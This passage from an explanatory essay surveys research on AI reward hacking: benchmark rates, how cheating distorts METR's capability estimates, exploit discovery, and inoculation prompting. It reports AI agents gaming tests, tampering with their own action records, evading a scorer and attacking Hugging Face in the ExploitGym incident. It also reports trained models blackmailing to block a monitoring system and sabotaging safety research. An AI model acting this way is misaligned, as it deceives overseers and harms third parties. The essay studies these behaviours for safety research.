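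Other comparisons are equally mixed. More capable models generally hacked more on the impossible SWE-bench tasks, but newer Claude models hacked less than an older one. *SpecBench* (2026) compared models' scores on visible tests with their scores on hidden ones. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, but the gap between the two scores was smaller for stronger models. A weak model may also fail a hidden test because it misunderstood the task, so the gap does not measure hacking alone.

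Hacking also distorts measurements of capability. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the attempts in which it cheated.

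| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several long tasks, and the resulting estimate had a plausible range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR also notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. If hacks count as capability, the models that hack most will tend to look more capable, so anyone who plots hacking against capability first has to decide whether to count them.

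These results contradict the claim that hacking always rises with capability. They do not test the condition, because none of the experiments separately measured how likely a model was to succeed honestly and how likely it was to tamper successfully.

### Finding an exploit

Training can reinforce hacking only if the model tries it. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. The prompt described the available exploits, so the model did not have to discover them. In the runs where it learned to hack, it hacked on nearly every attempt by the end of training. Models trained in a version of the environment without the exploits did not learn to hack.

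This comparison supports the prediction that better checks during training reduce hacking. But because of the hints, it cannot show how often the model would have hacked unprompted. In another condition, the model was first trained on documents that described hacking favourably, and it then learned to hack faster and more reliably. The documents contained both information about hacking and approval of it, so either could have caused the difference.

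*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) let models discover exploits for themselves while playing a series of text games. Three of the five models hacked in this setting, though they often needed several games to find the exploit. A model that had hacked once was much more likely to hack again. It may have reused the exploit from its record of earlier games, or the runs with an early hack may have involved models or games in which hacking was always more likely. The other two models may have been less inclined to hack, or they may never have found the exploit.

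### Agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. In an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs, the specified weakness could not be used to get the flag. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, examined why.

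Within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents had worked out how to produce a valid flag without doing the task. This should have been enough, because OpenAI had not implemented a check on how they obtained the flag. But the agents had read the paper about ExploitGym and expected the scorer to make that check. They spent days looking for ways to defeat it by replacing the target programs, altering the records of their own actions or interfering with the scoring.

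The agents responded to the payoffs they expected. A researcher who knew only the real scoring code would have predicted that the agents would submit the flag and stop. The theory can still explain what they did, but only with independent evidence of what they expected.

Investigators used AI to classify the reasoning that 100 agents wrote around the time they joined the attack. Of these agents, 97 showed interest in information about the scorer or access to it, and this seemed to be the main motive for about 60. About 30 seemed mainly to want solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The agents seem more to have been pursuing a score than repeating a rewarded habit, because they adapted their plans to a check they had only read about.

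A model can learn to pursue scores. METR makes this point about o3, which cheated in METR's tests even though it received no reward for its scores there, presumably because cheating had earned rewards in similar training tasks.

The agents' cooperation is harder to explain as each agent trying to raise its own score. Some tried to inform others about the scorer by running experiments that were likely to make their own tasks fail. Many of these agents had little to lose, because they had already seen a flag obtained in the wrong way and expected to be disqualified. But agents also shared tools that did nothing for their own tasks, and the investigators noticed none of the free-riding that limits an industry's spending on lobbying. One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which may have taught them to help each other generally.

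More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of a single research model, which fits the prediction that copies will share an exploit and a willingness to use it. However, the 533 were unusual in having found the board, usually while looking for a way to cheat on an impossible task. Most of the tens of thousands of other agents never appeared there. A few agents held back, including one that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data.

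METR lists several limits to its investigation. The records were so long that its staff relied heavily on an AI, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read them, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The staff did not have time to check the classification of motives in detail. OpenAI set the dates under investigation and could remove confidential information from the report. The incident is good evidence that agents can put great effort into understanding and fooling a scorer, but the percentages are rough.

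### Same score, different behaviour

Models given the same tasks and scoring engage in reward hacking at very different rates. On the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. On *BAITBENCH*, they ranged from 20.8 per cent for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Some of these differences may reflect skill rather than inclination. The two Claude models that never hacked on the first benchmark completed more than 86 per cent of its tasks, so they had fewer failures to cover up.

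A model's tendency to hack also varies between sets of tasks. *Coding or Cheating?* concluded from tests with Claude Opus 4.8 that recent Claude models no longer had the problem users had reported. But Luo and colleagues cite an audit by the software company Cursor, which found that the same model, at its highest setting, had looked up the published solution in 57 per cent of 731 runs.

METR pays human testers more for higher scores on its tasks, yet it knows of only one case in which a tester hacked a task the way models do. The testers had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them. They may also have worried about their reputation or future work, so their payoffs may have included more than money.

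Instructions can change a model's behaviour without changing how the tests score it. On one set of impossible tasks, GPT-5 hacked 92 per cent of the time under a loose prompt, but 1 per cent under a prompt that told it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. On the harder software tasks, a stricter prompt reduced its hacking rate only from 66 to 54 per cent. Letting it flag the task for a human and stop reduced the rate further, to 9 per cent, although flagging a task did not count as passing the tests. The same option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

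Other instructions had little effect. METR found that telling o3 not to cheat on one task made almost no difference. A prompt that stressed valid methods reduced hacking on *BAITBENCH* by about 6 percentage points. Unclear instructions cannot explain all of the remaining hacking. After o3 produced one plan to hack a task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

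Prompts do not cleanly separate motives from payoffs, because a model may treat an instruction as evidence about how someone will judge its work. If the prompt instructs it to stop at a flawed test, for example, it may infer that stopping will count as the right answer. Still, a developer who knew only how the tests were scored could not have predicted the drop from 92 to 1 per cent.

### How training described the hack

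Another kind of experiment keeps the score fixed during training and changes how the prompt describes hacking. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, used coding tasks with exploitable scores. According to Jose and Stastny's summary, models that learned to hack these tasks also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. When the training prompt described hacking as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, the models still hacked but did not develop the wider misconduct.

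Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama. One version of their prompt told the model that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". They then tested the trained models in other situations, including ones where a model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitoring system or frame a colleague for a legal violation. Models that had learned to hack without the special prompt behaved worse than before, while those trained with it scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

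Payoffs alone cannot explain this difference, because the tests rewarded the same exploits in both cases. Training probably strengthened different things along with the hack. Without the special prompt, the model was rewarded for doing something it had learned to associate with misconduct, whereas the prompt gave it permission to do the same thing. The fine for late parents in Haifa may also have changed what arriving late meant to them, but it changed the cost of lateness too, while the prompt did not change the score for the exploit.

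The payoff structure still predicted that both groups of models would learn to hack in training, but not how they would behave when they had a chance to blackmail someone. To predict that, a developer also needs to know what the model has learned to associate with the rewarded act. This is a bigger gap than Baumol accepted when he treated people's goals as fixed, because training that rewards an activity can also change the model's goals.

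The finding is still tentative. Jose and Stastny cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts in the models it tested. Jose and Stastny's own work used one model, with four or five training runs per condition, and relied on another AI model to judge misconduct.

The researchers also tried to inoculate the model before training, using about 56,000 artificial documents that presented hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of hacking and defended that view when challenged. But after it learned to hack, its average misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, higher than the 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents. Asking the model for its opinion of hacking would therefore have misled developers about how it would behave after further training.
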